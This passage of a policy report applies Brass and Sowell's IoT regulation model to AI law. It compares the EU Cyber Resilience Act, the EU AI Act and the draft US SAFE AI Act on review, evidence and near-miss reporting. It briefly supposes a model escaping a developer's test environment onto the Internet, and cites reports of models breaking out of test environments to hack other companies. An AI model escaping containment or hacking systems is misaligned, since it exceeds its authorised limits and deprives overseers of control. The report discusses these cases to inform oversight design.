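The Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers hardware and software, and one of its requirements addresses the harm to infrastructure directly, by telling makers to minimise their products' negative effects on services provided by other devices and networks. Its main dates separate the reporting of flaws from the review of the law:

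| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers begin reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The Act's full security requirements apply |
| By 11 September 2028 | ENISA delivers its first report on trends; the Commission reports on the reporting platform |
| By 11 December 2030, then every four years | The Commission evaluates and reviews the Act |

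A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available or, for a severe security incident, within a month of the 72-hour notice. These duties also cover products that reached the market before the full requirements apply, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

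The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA. The team passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, and gives the authorities that enforce product law the information they need. This gives government a channel for information from the field, and parts of it work within hours. But it mostly carries what manufacturers know about their own products, and in the Mirai attacks, network operators saw far more than the camera makers did.

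The Act does let operators, like anyone else, voluntarily report vulnerabilities, threats, incidents and near misses. If an outsider reports a flaw that attackers are exploiting, the response team must promptly tell the manufacturer. Voluntary reporting is the part of the system closest to Brass and Sowell's interface. But according to Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, ENISA left it for a later phase when it opened the reporting platform in September 2026.

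Reporting a flaw to an authority also does not by itself change the rules. A report can lead to a patch, a public warning or a recall while the legal requirements stay the same. Planned adaptation needs a commitment to review and a regular supply of new evidence. The Act provides both but connects them only loosely. ENISA must write a report on trends every two years and send it to a group of national representatives. The article on the Act's review does not require the Commission to use those reports or to consult network operators, although it could do both. The Commission could also act before 2030, the earliest date the Act sets for a general review.

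The number of reports may become a problem before then. The Act limits the number somewhat, because the duty to report vulnerabilities covers only those that attackers are exploiting.

Even so, a single flaw can generate many reports, because every manufacturer using the affected component must report once it confirms that its own product is affected. Markovic notes that firms must enter each notification in a web form because the platform's first version has no automated connection. Voluntary reports from operators will eventually take up the same staff's time, and the Act allows response teams to handle mandatory reports first.

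## How the article has been used, and how far its model fits AI

There is little record of how other researchers have used Brass and Sowell's article. EconPapers, an index of research mainly in economics and related fields, showed three citations in an entry last updated on 20 March 2025. The true number is probably higher, because the index may miss citations in law or computer science. The count does not show whether the citing authors used the model, disputed it or only listed the article among works on IoT security.

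A limited search found no later work that tests or criticises the model or applies it to AI, and no statement by Brass on how governments should regulate AI, though such work may well exist. In the abstract, Brass and Sowell recommend a planned interface for "disruptive technologies" in general and use the IoT as their case, so the model might extend to AI. They do not claim there that it suits AI, so the comparison below is this report's analysis of how well it would fit.

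### Similar proposals for AI

Several writers on AI have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024), written before the EU's AI Act entered into force, Reuel and Undheim argued that the rules for generative AI should develop alongside the technology. They also warned that flexible rules could lead to weak oversight and capture by industry.

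In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, February 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue more broadly that regulators should gather evidence throughout the life of a rule, change course when the evidence calls for it, and improve how they learn. They recall that early railway officials worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which could explode. They warn that AI regulators could just as easily guard against the wrong harm. They do not conclude that governments should wait, since inaction also shapes what happens. They concede that this approach is hard, because agreement on a rule is difficult to reach and institutions then prefer to leave it alone.

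They do not mention Brass or Sowell, and their essay leaves open whom a regulator should learn from. The IoT article tries to answer that question by naming these people and asking governments to plan how regulators will connect with them.

Lawmakers can also cope with change by writing definitions broad enough to cover technology that does not exist yet, as the EU did when it defined AI. In *Adaptive Regulation*, Schrepel examines why a law might still need to adapt and how to measure whether it does. A broad definition keeps a new kind of system within the scope of the law, but officials still have to find out whether the duties that come with it work for that system. For example, a rule on testing chatbots might formally apply to a team of AI agents but miss most of what can go wrong when they act together.

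*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* goes further and compares the EU's rules to an immune system that can detect threats but not respond to them. It proposes rules built in separable parts, real-time monitoring, several possible triggers for a review, and a record of past decisions. Brass and Sowell found that device regulators lacked feedback, whereas in this account the feedback exists but leads to no action. Planned adaptation needs both feedback and a response to it.

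### Four questions for an AI law

Readers can apply the model to any AI law by asking who has committed to reviewing the rules, who produces new evidence, who assesses that evidence independently, and how it reaches the people who can change the rules.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It also regulates developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those who develop the most capable models. The proposed US SAFE AI Act would cover the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Three members of the House of Representatives released an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026, and the draft text dates from 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the bill as the strongest of three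 serious ones before Congress.

| | EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to review | The Commission checks some lists every year and reviews the whole Act by August 2029, then every four years | The sponsors promise a law that adapts, but their announcement gives no timetable |
| New evidence | Companies monitor their products and report serious incidents; the Commission can test general-purpose models | Government evaluators test models inside the companies; developers report incidents |
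| Independent assessment | A scientific panel, independent of AI providers, advises on general-purpose models | Evaluators are independent of developers, but they work for the government that sets the standards |
| Route to the rule-maker | The panel can send alerts to the Commission, which can amend some lists and thresholds itself | Evaluators and standard-setters both belong to the federal government |

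The AI Act does best on the commitment to review. Each year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It can amend the high-risk list itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and it can adjust the amount of computing power above which the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. These powers are secondary rules in Sowell's sense. But the EU has to pass new legislation to change the bans or most of the duties.

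The Commission announced the first large revision of the Act in autumn 2025, ahead of this timetable and before the Act was fully in force. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that commentators saw the influence of the Trump administration, which had pressed the EU to loosen its rules. They defend revising the law in principle but are uneasy about how certain each side was that it was right. The episode resembles the dispute over the American soot limit, where a change of politics reopened the rule despite its review timetable.

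The Act has a gap in how it gathers evidence, and this gap matters more for AI than for most products. Suppose an unreleased model gets out of a developer's test environment and onto the Internet, but staff shut it down within an hour and nobody is hurt. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer may therefore have no duty to report a harmless escape, although a regulator would learn a great deal from it. American air-safety investigators study near misses for this reason.

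Under the SAFE AI Act, a government evaluator would already be inside the company. Hashim and colleagues explain that evaluators would test models before the company used them, even internally, and that the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The evaluator would have a good chance of hearing about the escape, and the government could act on it.

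To improve the rules, the evaluator would also have to pass the finding to the officials who write the standards. Those officials would then have to find out whether other developers' test environments had the same weakness, and tighten the standard if so. An official with access to several companies is well placed to notice a shared weakness, but a single developer can't do this. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes". Neither the release nor the account by Hashim and colleagues mentions a fixed date for reviewing the standards or a duty to use the evaluators' findings in those reviews. The sponsors are still asking experts for comments, so they have time to add both.

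They could also separate assessment from rule-making more clearly, as all five programmes studied by McCray and colleagues did. Under the SAFE AI Act, the same government would set the standards, test models against them and decide whether to block a release. If a model that passed its tests later caused harm, officials would have some reason to blame the developer rather than their own standard. An outside investigator who had no part in approving models would be freer to conclude that the test was poor.

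The two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations for testing. This separates the tester from the government, but a tester that the company chooses and pays may depend on that company. Hashim and colleagues report a related approach at the White House, whose AI task force, SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, unless someone other than the developer controls the appointment or publishes the results.

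### No obvious counterpart to network operators

The harder problem in applying Brass and Sowell's model to AI is finding the community at the other end of the interface. Mirai left traces that outsiders could observe without permission from the camera makers or the attackers. Much of the important evidence about an advanced AI model is not public, because it consists of internal test results, training records and the behaviour of unreleased systems.

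Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups made this complaint in a letter to the US Senate in September. They wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what the models can do or whether companies keep their safety commitments. Some leading developers had promised more openness, but the groups pointed out that when disclosure is voluntary, the company decides how much to reveal. The groups were arguing for binding rules, so their account of the companies is not neutral. But their point about access would hold even for an honest developer, because outsiders would still be relying on what the developer chose to show them.

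The staff who build and test AI models have knowledge closest to that of network operators. They see failures first and can often fix them. But they work for competing companies, and a developer that describes a failure in detail may reveal how its model works or give regulators a reason to delay it.

Network operators also work for rival firms, so competition alone does not rule out an operational community. The operators keep talking because they depend on one another. Pakistan Telecom's false route affected YouTube, and neither company could have repaired the damage alone. AI developers have a weaker reason to cooperate. A serious accident at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them, but a developer can usually correct its own model without a rival's help.

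Independent evaluators and security researchers are a second candidate. They have more freedom to publish and can check one another's methods, but they have less access than network operators, who work on systems they run themselves. Outside evaluators can test only the model and tools that a developer supplies, and may not learn how the developer later changes the model. A law that guaranteed access would help this group become more like an operational community. The regulator would then be building the community as well as the channel, which goes beyond what Brass and Sowell propose for the IoT, where operators had organised themselves long before anyone considered regulating IoT devices.

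The article's model carries over well to AI-driven attacks on networks, because the network operators it relies on are still the right people to ask. Congresswoman Jacobs refers to AI models that have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Such attacks cross networks, so the people who run and defend those networks can observe them, whatever the developer's records contain. They could tell a regulator when an attack behaves unlike earlier ones, even if they cannot tell which AI model is behind it. The article's model carries over badly to harms such as unfair screening of job applicants, because the traces are scattered across employers' files and no technical community monitors them all.

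### Companies that set their own standards

The AI Act leaves much of its detail to technical standards. A company that follows the official European standards for high-risk systems is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, so the people who write the standards largely decide what the law requires in practice.

Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, warns that providers increasingly set the standards for their own systems. Public bodies were supposed to set these standards but mostly have not. The European standards organisations, for example, missed an August 2025 deadline. A company that must make decisions in the meantime will use its own tests and thresholds, and a later official standard may adopt what the largest companies already do.

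Industry influence is a concern as well as delay. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) alleges that large technology companies are "in the driving seat" when the European bodies write AI standards. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so one would expect it to take this view. But the claim is somewhat plausible, because these bodies are private organisations that industry has long dominated. They used to deal mainly with matters such as machine safety and chemicals in toys, whereas AI standards also touch on discrimination and other rights, where engineers from the regulated companies have no special authority.

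Attempts to speed up the work can give regulators less reason to trust the resulting standards. *European standardization in flux* cites a press report from October 2025 that the EU's AI standard-setters had paused their consensus process. Consensus is slow, but it makes drafters answer objections. If they set it aside to meet a deadline, the regulator gets a standard sooner but can be less confident that it has withstood criticism.

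Industry also started most IoT security standards, and rules written by the people they govern can work. They work for Internet addresses partly because the engineers who write them face most of the consequences of a mistake. With AI, the company writes the test, but a job applicant or a hacked business suffers much of the harm. The interface would have to include people who can speak for those groups, or at least assessors whom the developers do not appoint.

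### Capabilities that change faster than the rules

The AI Act's first full review is due five years after the law's adoption, and AI developers can release several generations of models between one review and the next. The annual check on the high-risk list shortens the delay for one part of the law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem.

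The draft partly makes up for this by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt dangerous activity almost as soon as the law passes. Combining a quick response with a slower review of the underlying standards is sensible, and aviation has a similar arrangement. But someone has to notice an emergency before the Secretary can act on it. If the evaluators arrive 18 months after this power takes effect, the Secretary would have to rely until then on what developers and outsiders choose to report.

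The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. The IoT article's abstract has no equivalent to these powers. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could in effect use them to ban fully automated AI research.

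Brass and Sowell treat the pace of change as something the regulator must keep up with. Nobody could have ordered Mirai's creators to work more slowly, but frontier AI developers are identifiable companies, so a government can at least try to slow the technology down until the evidence catches up. The government would still need the feedback that Brass and Sowell's model describes, because CAISI could not enforce a limit on capabilities without a reliable way to measure them. Limits on computing power or other resources would be easier to check, but they would correspond less closely to the danger.

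### Whether rules should wait for evidence of harm

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the chartered engineer who writes as prof serious (2026) argues that regulators are moving too early and objects to rules based on speculative harms. Such a rule can restrict the experiments that would show whether the danger is real, which prolongs the uncertainty used to justify it. Developers may also design their systems around the rule, and those design choices may be much harder to undo than the rule is to repeal. Planned adaptation does not fully answer this objection, because a scheduled review can change the law without reversing what companies built in the meantime.

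The alternative that prof serious proposes is close to Brass and Sowell's interface. An observatory would receive data on how people use AI, collect reports of incidents and near misses, and employ enough experts to interpret them. It would pass its findings directly to bodies that could quickly demand changes to a system or restrict a particular use, and those findings would also shape later regulation. Under this proposal, evidence from testing and near misses could justify government action before people are hurt.

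That answers part of the reply from Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, who compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. The remaining disagreement is about harms that leave no time for correction. The groups that wrote to the Senate believe advanced AI poses catastrophic and possibly existential risks. If they are right, a regulator cannot rely on learning from the first disaster the way aviation regulators have, and near misses become the main source of evidence.

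Developers also have the least reason to disclose near misses, so the observatory could not work on voluntary reports alone. Even a government that prefers to wait for evidence would need to start with one binding rule that requires companies to report near misses and give assessors access. Legislators can write that rule without first deciding which of AI's possible harms are real.
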